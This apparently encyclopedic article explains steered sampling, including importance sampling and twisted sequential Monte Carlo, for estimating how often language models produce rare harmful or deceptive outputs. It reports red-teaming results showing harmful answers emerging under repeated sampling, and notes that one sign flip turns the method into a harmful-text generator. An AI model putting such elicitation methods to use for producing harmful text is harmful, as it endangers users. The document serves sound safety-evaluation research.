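# Steering a language model's sampling toward a target behaviour for safety evaluation

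## Why evaluators steer a model's sampling

Steered sampling is a family of statistical methods for testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each one partly at random. An evaluator studying a rare behaviour, such as deception or harmful advice, can bias these choices so that the behaviour appears often enough to examine. If the evaluator also records how strong the bias was, they can often estimate how frequently the behaviour would appear without it.

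Engineers and statisticians developed these methods before language models existed, to study events too rare to wait for. Researchers have applied them to the safety testing of language models mostly since 2024.

### How a model picks the next token

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a mathematical function. It takes in a list of tokens, namely the prompt and whatever the model has written so far, and returns one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

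probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. It repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end of the text.

Suppose a vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 87.6%, 11.9% and 0.6%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the third token's probability to about 1 in 22,000. Operators can also use greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, or top-k and nucleus sampling, which discard the unlikely tokens and draw from the rest.

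The same prompt gives different outputs because each token is drawn at random. A different token early in a reply changes the logits for every later one, so two replies that differ at the third word may have nothing in common after that. A rollout is one complete output, conversation or agent run. The probability of a single output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The softmax never returns exactly zero, so without top-k or nucleus cut-offs every possible text has a nonzero probability. Evaluators therefore learn more from estimating how probable a given harmful sentence is than from asking whether the model could ever write it.

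To count occurrences of the target behaviour (the behaviour under study), the evaluator needs a judge, which is a classifier or a second language model that labels each output by whether it shows that behaviour. For example, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model to label replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

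What counts as part of the model also matters. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function alone and treat the sampling settings, the content filters and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) as background conditions. Users interact with the deployed model, which is the core function together with these conditions. The base model is the fixed, unsteered model whose behaviour the evaluator studies, whether or not it has had safety training.

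### The arithmetic of deployment

Let p be the probability that one query produces the target behaviour, and n the number of queries. The expected number of occurrences is n × p, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, take a behaviour with a probability of one in a million and a service that handles a million queries a day. The expected count is one a day. (Some days bring two or three and others none; the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.)

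Now suppose the developer tests the model with 1,000 rollouts before release. The chance of seeing the behaviour even once is about 0.1%, so the test will almost certainly find no failures. That result is weak reassurance, because zero failures in 1,000 rollouts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. At a million queries a day, that would be 3,000 failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million behaviour at least once, the developer would need about three million rollouts. Measuring its rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take about a hundred million.

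Real test sets are much smaller than that. They typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*), while deployed models handle billions a day. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. A failure with an average rate of one in a million across all those messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. This calculation requires a rate averaged over real traffic. A rate measured on harmful requests applies only to the harmful requests that users send, which are far fewer.

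Even very large tests can fail to measure rare behaviours. Before releasing a model, OpenAI replays past conversations to it and examines its responses. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a study that drew on about 1.3 million conversations could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At mid-2025 message volumes, a behaviour at that limit would appear about 12,500 times a day.

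### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues tested how much harmful behaviour a small number of samples can miss. They gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The requests were plain, with no attempt to trick the model. For each request, they generated one greedy output and then 10,000 outputs at temperature 1. StrongREJECT's judge, a small fine-tuned language model, scored each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

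| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests that get a harmful answer rises from five to about 230 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from one to 56 for Olmo-3-7B. The models' ranking can also change. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to 1,000 samples per request, but to more requests beyond that. A buyer who compared the two on a handful of samples would have picked the wrong model, at least for a service where users can ask repeatedly.

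The 74.0% is a share of requests, so it is a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves on any one of them. A request whose true probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000 still has a 63% chance of being counted in the right-hand column. The two columns differ in sampling method as well as sample size, but the difference in method probably explains little of the gap, since the share of affected requests climbed steadily as the researchers drew more samples.

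The judge is a bigger worry. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would enter the right-hand column without the model having given a harmful answer. Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least with Olmo's style of refusal, but Angell and colleagues list judge mistakes as a source of error. The five models are also small, so the result may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots, which often have filters too.

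Still, it is hard to dispute that many requests that look safe after one try have a small, non-zero probability of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in repeated sampling. The brute-force experiment took more than three million outputs per model. Angell and colleagues then used a steered sampler to estimate the same probabilities with far fewer samples.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

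A harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 tries may be good evidence about a model's capabilities but evidence of only a weak disposition. Harding and Sharadin say a model has a capability to do something when it "would reliably succeed" at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent with intentions. A disposition, which much of the literature calls a propensity, is what a model tends to do over a stated range of situations.

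*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. It produces the best allocation when those factors are absent. Its failures come from this tendency, so a test of its planning skill would not predict them. In the paper's experiments, capability and propensity measurements together predicted performance better than either did alone.

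Across models, capability is also a poor guide to propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of unsafe tendencies in areas such as cybersecurity, found only a weak correlation between a model's propensity score and its rating for general language ability, so more capable models were not reliably safer or more dangerous.

Dispositions are the harder of the two to establish, because a claim about a disposition covers a range of situations. A model may flatter users who ask for feedback on a poem but be blunt with users who ask about tax. A model's description of its own conduct is also a poor substitute for observing that conduct. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of tests that try to establish how a model behaves in real deployment by describing a scenario to it and grading its reply.

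### Changing the prompt or changing the draw

An evaluator looking for a rare behaviour can try many prompts until one produces it. Most red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, works this way. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the prompt fixed and steer the output by biasing the sampling of tokens.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use greedy decoding in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, so each prompt has exactly one response and the only randomness is in the choice of prompt. They argue that automated red-teaming finds where a model fails without measuring how probable the failure is, because the search deliberately moves towards prompts that cause failures. Their own method produces a probability, but only relative to an artificial distribution of prompts, and they warn against reading it as a forecast of what users will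 see.

For outputs, the natural quantity to measure is the elicitation probability, Jones and colleagues' term for the chance that one output sampled for a given prompt shows the behaviour. Because it is defined for a single prompt, it requires no assumption about which prompts people send, but it describes only that prompt. A steered sample is also a response to the evaluator's original prompt, whereas an input search may end with a prompt so odd that no ordinary user would type it.

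Steering requires more access to a model than prompting does. Eshra and colleagues could test two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by sending prompts and reading the replies. An evaluator who biases the token draws and then corrects for the bias needs at least the model's token probabilities, and for some methods its weights, the internal numbers set by training. In practice, only developers and outside testers with special access can do this, unless the model's weights are public.

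### Where steering fits among other tests

Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability or behaviour during testing, and most of it involves no steering. The most common method uses a fixed set of prompts, often chosen to be difficult or adversarial, and samples one or a few outputs per prompt. Some research teams draw hundreds of samples per prompt. Others use automated auditors such as Bloom, which generates its own test scenarios and measures how often a behaviour appears in them. Developers also test modified versions of the model, such as a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse.

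Tests can reveal a problem, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible. Steering is one way to raise that bound, especially when the behaviour is too rare to find by repeated sampling.

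*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which applied the sampler in its title to language models, presents steered sampling as a way to make red-teaming more efficient and to estimate or bound the probabilities of rare behaviours. The paper also includes a warning that reversing one sign in the technique makes it produce harmful text instead of harmless text. Evaluators can also use steered samples to test capabilities, and developers can use them as training data.

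These uses need different evidence, and a sampler that is good for one may be useless for another. Evaluators looking for examples need outputs that show the behaviour, which a person can check by reading them, and that differ in more than wording. They can leave until later the question of how often the base model would produce those outputs. Evaluators estimating a probability need to know how likely each output was with and without steering, and should compare the estimate with brute-force sampling wherever the behaviour is common enough to allow it.

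A capability test depends on whether the answer is correct and whether the model can repeat it. A single success could be luck, and a sampler that pushes hard towards the right answer may have supplied part of it. Training data is judged by how well the trained system works. A developer who trains a filter on steered examples has to show that it catches misbehaviour in ordinary, unsteered outputs, and the examples might be good enough for that even without reliable probabilities.

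## Describing a target behaviour as a probability distribution

An evaluator who wants to steer a model toward a behaviour, and later to correct for the steering, first has to state which outputs to aim for and in what proportions. The target distribution is that statement. To build it, take every output the base model could write for a given prompt, multiply the output's probability by a score, and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

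σ(x) = p₀(x) × s(x) ÷ Z, with Z = Σₓ p₀(x) × s(x)

Here x is a complete output, p₀(x) is its probability under the base model, and s(x) is a score of zero or more from the judge. The normalising constant Z is a sum over every possible output. Each prompt has its own target and Z.

If the judge answers yes or no, s(x) is 1 for outputs that show the behaviour and 0 for all others. The sum then includes only the probabilities of misbehaving outputs, so Z is the probability that one rollout misbehaves. The target distribution contains only misbehaving outputs and keeps their relative probabilities. If one harmful reply is three times as likely as another under the base model, it is also three times as likely under the target.

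A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a model's first token is always either a or b. The behaviour is rare after a and less rare after b:

| First token | Probability of the token | Probability of the behaviour afterwards | Probability of both | Share of the target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 15% |
| b | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 85% |
| Total | 1.0 | | Z = 0.0059 | 100% |

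Only 10% of all outputs begin with b, but 85% of the misbehaving ones do. An evaluator could sample from this target by rejection sampling, which means running the base model repeatedly and keeping only the outputs that the judge flags. This method is exact, but each kept output takes about 170 rollouts here, and rarer behaviours take far more.

Sampling from the target is also different from searching for the single most probable misbehaving output. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) reports that an intensive search for LLaMA-7b's most probable continuation of "The Fed says" returned the single word "no", which has a probability of only about 1 in 125,000. Any particular long reply is even less probable, because the long replies divide their much larger total probability among an enormous number of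 variants. The most probable harmful output could be just as unrepresentative of the harmful outputs that users would see.

### Graded scores and the link to reinforcement learning

Some judges return a grade instead of a yes or no. If the grade is the judge's probability that the output shows the behaviour, the evaluator can use it directly as s(x), and Z becomes the average of that probability over the base model's outputs. For a general reward r(x), which may be negative, the usual choice is an exponential:

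s(x) = exp(r(x) / β)

The constant β sets how strongly the reward counts, and a smaller β gives it more weight. If misbehaving outputs in the earlier example get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, misbehaving outputs make up 1.6% of the target distribution at β = 1, 47% at β = 0.2 and about 99% at β = 0.1. The yes-or-no target is the limit as β shrinks to zero. Z is no longer a probability in this version (at β = 0.2 it is about 1.87). Conventions differ between papers. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* multiplies the reward by β, so a large β there means strong steering.

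The same distribution appears in the training of chatbots. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to raise the average reward of its outputs. If reward were the only aim, the best possible model would write its single highest-scoring output every time. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing π for the model in training, the objective is:

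J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π, p₀)

KL(π, p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(x) / p₀(x)) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Writing the reward as β × log s(x), and p₀(x) × s(x) as Z × σ(x), turns the objective into:

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π, σ)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never above zero, so the objective is highest when π equals σ. Ideally, then, this training produces the target distribution.

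Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) made this argument for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the starting model as a prior belief about what text to write and the reward as evidence, so that training updates the prior in light of the reward. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) had already described distributions over whole sequences with an unknown normalising constant, and Korbak and colleagues take the yes-or-no version from Khalifa and colleagues (2021). Lew and colleagues then treated writing under constraints as the same kind of inference and built a sampler for it.

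The outputs of a model trained to misbehave may not be samples from the target distribution, so the model is better used as a proposal, meaning a source of samples whose distribution still needs correcting. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that the mathematical result describes training that has converged and is only suggestive of what happens in practice. Developers may also stop training early instead of using an explicit penalty, and the paper expresses doubt that the result holds in that case.

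Korbak and colleagues also point out that choosing a target and sampling from it are separate tasks that can fail independently. In safety evaluation, a poor target is usually the judge's fault, since Z is strictly the probability that the judge flags an output. Suppose a behaviour truly occurs once in a million outputs and the judge wrongly flags one ordinary output in 10,000. About 99% of the target distribution would then consist of the judge's mistakes, and a better sampler would reproduce them more accurately rather than remove them.

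### Why the target is hard to sample from

A language model generates text from left to right, but the judge scores complete outputs. Drawing the first token with the correct probability therefore requires the score of every possible continuation of that token.

Lew and colleagues asked for continuations of "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters. A simple sampler, which blocks only tokens that would immediately break the rule, wrote "infl". That is four letters long, but every natural ending makes the word too long. A sampler that follows the target distribution shifts probability from the start, away from such openings and toward early tokens that leave room to finish.

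The missing information is the value of a partial output, meaning the average score the base model would get if it finished the output on its own. For a yes-or-no judge, the value is the probability that the finished output shows the behaviour. Write h for a partial output and hu for the same output with token u added. The values then satisfy a recursion:

V(h) = Σᵤ p₀(u | h) × V(hu)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the value of a finished output is its score. We can compute every earlier value by working backwards from the finished outputs. The value before any token is generated is Z.

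The ideal rule for choosing the next token follows:

σ(u | h) = p₀(u | h) × V(hu) ÷ V(h)

The sampling rule multiplies each token's base probability by the value after the token and divides it by the value before it. The recursion guarantees that the resulting probabilities add up to one over all possible next tokens. Multiplying these probabilities over all the tokens of an output gives the target, p₀(x) × s(x) ÷ Z, because every intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancels.

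In the example, the value is 0.0059 at the start, 0.001 after a and 0.05 after b. The ideal rule therefore draws b with probability 0.1 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0059, or about 0.85, and a with probability 0.15. It draws later tokens the same way, so every output misbehaves. If the first token is b, that token is about 8.5 times as likely as before, and the rest of a misbehaving output is 20 times as likely. If the first token is a, the factors are about 0.17 and 1,000. In both cases, a misbehaving output becomes about 170 times as likely as before, which is a factor of 1 ÷ Z.

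For an exponentiated reward, β × log V is the "soft value" used in reinforcement learning, and the recursion is a form of the soft Bellman equation. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) use that equation in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* to establish a one-to-one correspondence between next-token models and models that score whole sequences, so a next-token version of the target exists in principle. Korbak and colleagues note that a network of a given design may not be able to represent it.

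Computing this value exactly is infeasible for real models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of the sum over possible outputs for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of just ten tokens. Computing the value exactly would also be circular, because the value before the first token is Z, the probability the evaluator set out to estimate. Practical samplers therefore have to use approximate values, such as the learned twist functions of twisted sequential Monte Carlo.

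### Importance sampling

An approximate sampler draws from a proposal q, which differs from the target. Importance sampling corrects for the difference. The derivation multiplies and divides each term of Z by q(x):

Z = Σₓ p₀(x) × s(x) = Σₓ q(x) × [p₀(x) × s(x) ÷ q(x)]

The right-hand side is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the quantity in square brackets. That quantity is the importance weight w(x). For a yes-or-no judge, it is p₀(x) ÷ q(x) for a misbehaving output and zero for any other. The evaluator draws N outputs from the proposal and takes the mean of their weights:

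estimate of Z = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) ÷ N

Each weight has an expected value of Z, so the estimate is unbiased for any N. If the evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times, the average of the estimates would approach the true probability, even with a crude proposal.

This holds as long as the proposal gives a nonzero probability to every output that has both a nonzero base probability and a nonzero score. Angell and colleagues ask for slightly more, a nonzero probability for every output the base model could write, which guarantees the condition is met whatever the judge flags. Applying top-k or nucleus cut-offs to the proposal but not to the base model can break the condition.

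Yang and colleagues write the weight of an output as a product with one factor for each token, the base model's probability for that token divided by the proposal's. Small differences between the two models' probabilities therefore compound. If the proposal made each of 200 tokens in a misbehaving output 5% less likely than the base model does, the output's weight would be about 28,500.

Three ways of sampling from the a/b model show how much the choice of proposal matters. The second takes its first token from the base model and follows the ideal rule only from the next token on. Like the sampler that got stuck on "infl", it starts without taking the target behaviour into account.

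| Proposal | Samples that misbehave | Misbehaving samples that begin with b | Weight of a misbehaving sample | Effective sample size of 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.59% | 85% | 1 | about 6 |
| Ideal rule after the first token | 100% | 10% | 0.001 after a, 0.05 after b | about 139 |
| Ideal rule throughout | 100% | 85% | 0.0059 | 1,000 |

All three give unbiased estimates. For the second, the average weight is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, which is 0.0059 again. But someone who read its samples without looking at the weights would think that misbehaviour nearly always begins with a, when it usually doesn't.

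The last row is the perfect proposal. Since it equals the target, a misbehaving output has probability p₀(x) ÷ Z under it, and dividing p₀(x) by that leaves Z. Every sample therefore has the same weight, 0.0059, and one sample would be enough to find Z. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing Z, but it is the ideal to aim for. Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into a part due to how rarely the behaviour appears in the samples and a part due to unequal weights. In the example, the base model has only the first part, the second proposal has only the second, and the perfect proposal has neither.

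### Self-normalised weights

An evaluator often wants to know more than the rate, such as what share of the misbehaving outputs begin with b or contain a false statement. These shares are averages over the target distribution. The evaluator can estimate each one by adding up the weights of the sampled outputs that have the property and dividing by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose the second proposal produces 100 outputs, 90 beginning with a and 10 with b. Their weights add up to 90 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.59. The b outputs contribute 0.50 of that, so they correctly receive 85% of the total weight even though they are only a tenth of the samples. The evaluator can also draw one output from the set in proportion to these weights and treat it as an approximate sample from the target.

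Self-normalised estimates have a small bias because each is a ratio of two quantities that vary from run to run. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) notes that the bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, but can be far from negligible when N is small.

The plain average is usually the better choice for estimating Z. Statisticians use self-normalisation when they know a distribution only up to a constant. A language model's probabilities are already normalised, so the evaluator does not need self-normalisation to estimate a rate. Owen's (2018) lecture slides *Monte Carlo* describe the drawback of using it anyway. The evaluator would have to divide by the total weight of all the sampled outputs, including harmless ones. Even the best proposal would then draw half its samples from outputs without the behaviour, so the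 variance could no longer fall to zero.

### Effective sample size

The last column of the table comes from a formula that statisticians usually trace to a 1992 report by Augustine Kong:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is N when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. For the second proposal, the 100 outputs above give 0.59² ÷ 0.02509, or about 14. They are roughly as informative about the target as 14 outputs drawn from it directly.

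Owen uses the measure when estimating the chance that a ten-task software project takes more than 70 days when it should take 15. He first made every task four times as long on average, which produced plenty of late projects. The effective sample size was only 4.9 out of 10,000, and a single simulated project held 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 samples, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the variance was roughly 1,200 times lower than without importance sampling. The first attempt had made late projects common, but in ways that were unlikely under the original distribution. A language-model sampler can have the same problem if it produces harmful text through wording that the base model would hardly ever use.

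A low effective sample size is a useful warning, but a high one is only weak evidence that an estimate is reliable. Elvira and colleagues object that the formula rests on unrealistic assumptions and doesn't account for what the evaluator is trying to estimate. For example, the second proposal has a low effective sample size overall, but 1,000 samples from it would include about 900 equally weighted examples of misbehaviour after *a*, which is excellent for studying that route.

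The effective sample size can also be high when the estimate is badly wrong, because the formula uses only the samples that the evaluator happened to draw. Suppose a fourth proposal follows the ideal rule after the first token but chooses b only once in 1,000 outputs. Its estimates are unbiased, but in a run of 1,000 samples there is a 37% chance that b never appears. All the weights are then equal, the effective sample size is at its maximum of 1,000, and the estimate is 0.0009, less than a sixth of the true value. If b appears exactly once, that output has a weight of 5 and the estimate is right, at 0.0059, but the effective sample size drops to 1.4.

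## Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling weights an output only after the model has finished it. If the opening words make the target behaviour almost impossible, the model still writes the rest, which wastes compute on a rollout with a weight of zero. Sequential Monte Carlo avoids much of this waste by extending many partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. It periodically copies the promising particles and drops the others.

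Deciding which particles are promising requires estimating their value. Lew and colleagues' sampler used information from at most the next few tokens. That is enough to enforce a limit on word length, but a judge may not recognise deception until the reply is complete. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* therefore trains a neural network, the twist function ψ, to estimate how likely a partial output is to end in the target behaviour.

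### Extending, weighing and copying

The sampler begins with K empty particles. At each token position, it goes through three steps:

1. It extends every particle by one token drawn from the proposal q, which can be the base model itself.
2. It computes an incremental weight for every particle.
3. It draws K particles from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. A particle with a large weight may come up several times and one with a small weight not at all.

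For a partial output h and a new token u, the incremental weight is:

wₜ = [p₀(u | h) ÷ q(u | h)] × [ψ(hu) ÷ ψ(h)]

The first factor is the usual correction for steering. The second is above one if the new token makes the behaviour look more likely and below one if it makes it look less likely. The sampler sets the twist of an empty particle to 1. At the last position, T, the judge's score s(x) replaces ψ(hu), and the sampler does not resample again.

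To estimate Z, the evaluator averages the weights at each position and multiplies the averages:

estimate of Z = w̄₁ × w̄₂ × … × w̄_T

Here w̄ₜ is the mean of the K weights at position t. The product has to include the last position, since that is the only place where the judge's score enters. (The paper's pseudocode stops one position early, but its equation for the estimate runs to the end.)

Suppose the sampler runs 1,000 particles on the a/b model from the earlier example, where the behaviour follows a with probability 0.001 and b with probability 0.05. The base model is the proposal, the twists are exact, and the sampler resamples once, after the first token. The expected numbers are:

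| | Particles beginning with a | Particles beginning with b |
|---|---|---|
| Number after the first token | 900 | 100 |
| Weight of each | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Share of the total weight | 15% | 85% |
| Number after resampling | 153 | 847 |
| Misbehaving outputs without resampling | 0.9 | 5 |
| Misbehaving outputs with resampling | 0.15 | 42 |

The average weight at the first step is 0.0059. At the final step, a misbehaving output gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 if it began with a and 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 if it began with b. Every other output gets zero. These final weights average 1 in expectation, so the expected estimate is 0.0059 × 1 = 0.0059, the true value of Z.

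Resampling gives the evaluator about seven times as many misbehaving outputs to read, but the estimate of Z is no more precise than one from 1,000 ordinary rollouts. In about 86% of runs, no *a* particle misbehaves and the estimate is about 0.0050. In the rest, a single *a* particle with a weight of 1,000 roughly doubles the estimate. The sampler had no guidance after the first token, when most of the uncertainty remained. In a longer output, it could resample many times as the behaviour gradually became more likely, so no single step would need such large weights.

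### Wrong twists still give an unbiased estimate

Twists are estimates and can be wrong. Without resampling, the product of a particle's weights is still the ordinary importance weight, because the twists cancel just as the values do in the ideal sampling rule.

Resampling does not change a particle's expected contribution to the estimate. A particle with three times the average weight gets three copies on average, but each copy then has only the average weight. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of particles and any twists, as long as no twist is zero for a partial output that could still end in the behaviour.

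Bad twists instead make the estimate vary more from run to run. Suppose the twists in the example were swapped, with 0.05 for a and 0.001 for b. Resampling would then leave only about two b particles out of 1,000. The estimates would still average 0.0059 over many runs, but about a third of runs would contain no misbehaving outputs and return zero. Most of the others would return about 0.001 or 0.002. Roughly one run in ten would contain a misbehaving b output and return 0.045 or more.

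An evaluator who ran this sampler once would probably conclude that the model was safer than it is. Large overestimates are less of a danger because the estimate is never negative and its average equals the true probability. It can therefore be at least 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of runs, while no comparable limit applies to underestimates.

### Using the twists to choose tokens

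So far the twists have only decided which particles survive. They can also steer the choice of each token, through what the paper calls the twist-induced proposal:

q(u | h) = p₀(u | h) × ψ(hu) ÷ Σᵥ p₀(v | h) × ψ(hv)

This is the ideal sampling rule with the twist in place of the unknown value.

With this proposal, the incremental weight is the sum in the denominator divided by ψ(h). This weight does not depend on which token the sampler drew, so the proposal has the lowest one-step variance for a given set of twists. In the a/b model with exact twists, every particle has a weight of 0.0059 after the first token, whether it begins with a or b.

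The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the twist network has to score every possible next token in one pass, as a language model does with its logits. The judge is a separate classifier, and scoring every possible last token with it would mean running it on tens of thousands of candidate endings. The sampler therefore uses a learned approximation of the judge to draw the last token, and calls the real judge once per particle to compute the final weight.

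### Contrastive twist learning

The training method that the paper introduces, contrastive twist learning, compares two sets of partial outputs. The positive examples come from the target distribution, cut off after t tokens. The negative examples come from the distribution that the current twists imply, which is proportional to p₀(h) × ψ(h). Training raises the twist on the positive examples and lowers it on the negative ones:

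direction of update = average of ∇log ψ over positives − average of ∇log ψ over negatives

The procedure minimises KL(σ, π) at every length t, where σ is the target and π is the distribution that the twists imply. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the network's weights. Once σ and π match, the averages in the gradient cancel and learning stops.

The order of σ and π matters because KL(σ, π) is large when the twists give a low probability to partial outputs that lead to the behaviour, whereas KL(π, σ) is large when the twists favour partial outputs that are rare under the target. Giving too low a probability is the worse mistake for a sampler that discards particles, because discarding an opening also rules out all its continuations. Matching each length separately is also meant to keep poor twists at early positions from pruning openings that would have scored highly later.

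If the behaviour is common enough, the evaluator can get exact positive examples by rejection sampling from the base model. Otherwise, the method runs the sampler with its current twists and weights the finished outputs using the judge's true score. These weighted outputs may approximate the target poorly early in training, but they improve as the twists improve, provided the sampler finds some misbehaviour to begin with.

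### Upper and lower bounds on log Z

A single estimate of Z gives no indication of how close it is. The paper's solution is to bound log Z from both sides. The simplest case has one particle and no resampling. Its weight is Z × σ(x) ÷ q(x), so its logarithm is log Z + log(σ(x) ÷ q(x)). Averaging over samples from the proposal and over samples from the target gives:

average of log w under q = log Z − KL(q, σ)

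average of log w under σ = log Z + KL(σ, q)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the first average is a lower bound on log Z and the second an upper bound.

In the earlier example, where the proposal samples its first token from the base model and then follows the ideal rule, the two averages are −6.52 and −3.59. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.0015 and 0.028, on either side of the true 0.0059. With more particles, both bounds move closer to log Z.

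For sequential Monte Carlo, the lower bound on log Z is the average logarithm of the estimates from ordinary runs. For the upper bound, the evaluator plants one exact sample from the target among the particles. The sampler must keep at least one copy of it at every resampling step, while the other K − 1 particles evolve as usual. The planted output guarantees that the run includes a success, which raises the estimate on average. If the planted output came from an approximate sampler, it might belong to a type that the sampler already finds easily. The average could then fall below log Z and would no longer be an upper bound.

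The gap between the bounds also provides a check on sampling quality. Suppose the sampler returns one finished output, chosen with probability proportional to its final weight. The sum of the KL divergences between that output's distribution and the target, taken in both directions, is at most the gap. A small gap therefore shows that the samples are close to the target, but a large gap doesn't show that they are far from it.

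For most behaviours, the evaluator has to find the exact sample by running the unsteered model until it misbehaves. The check therefore works for rare behaviours that are still common enough to find this way, but usually not for the rarest ones, where it would be most useful. The evaluator also has to average each bound over enough runs, because a few runs that all miss the same type of misbehaviour can make the lower bound look more certain than it is.

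### The 2024 experiments

The paper's first experiment used TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The target was stories that a toxicity classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. These are so rare that finding exact samples by running the base model can take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

Importance sampling with the base model as proposal generally produced no story over the threshold. Adding resampling with learned twists brought the two bounds close together, but only with many particles. The twist-induced proposal did so with orders of magnitude fewer. Resampling neither helped nor hurt when tokens were sampled from this proposal, so nearly all of the benefit in this test came from the learned proposal.

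The next three experiments compared single samples from six learned proposals, without resampling. The first again used toxic stories, but with the classifier's probability of toxicity as a graded score. In the second, GPT-2 Medium wrote product reviews, and the target favoured reviews that a sentiment classifier rated as one-star. In the third, an infilling task, TinyStories had to write 15 tokens that led naturally into a given ten-token continuation. The researchers averaged the infilling results over 2,000 continuations.

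Four of the proposals used twists, trained with contrastive learning, SIXO, FUDGE, or a reinforcement-learning loss that enforces the recursion between successive values. SIXO trains a classifier to tell target samples from base-model samples, and FUDGE trains one to predict how the base model's completion will turn out. The other two proposals were fine-tuned language models without twists. One was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the other with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which fits the model to samples from the target.

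Each cell shows KL(q, σ) followed by KL(σ, q), and lower is better:

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Reinforcement-learning twists | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
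| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

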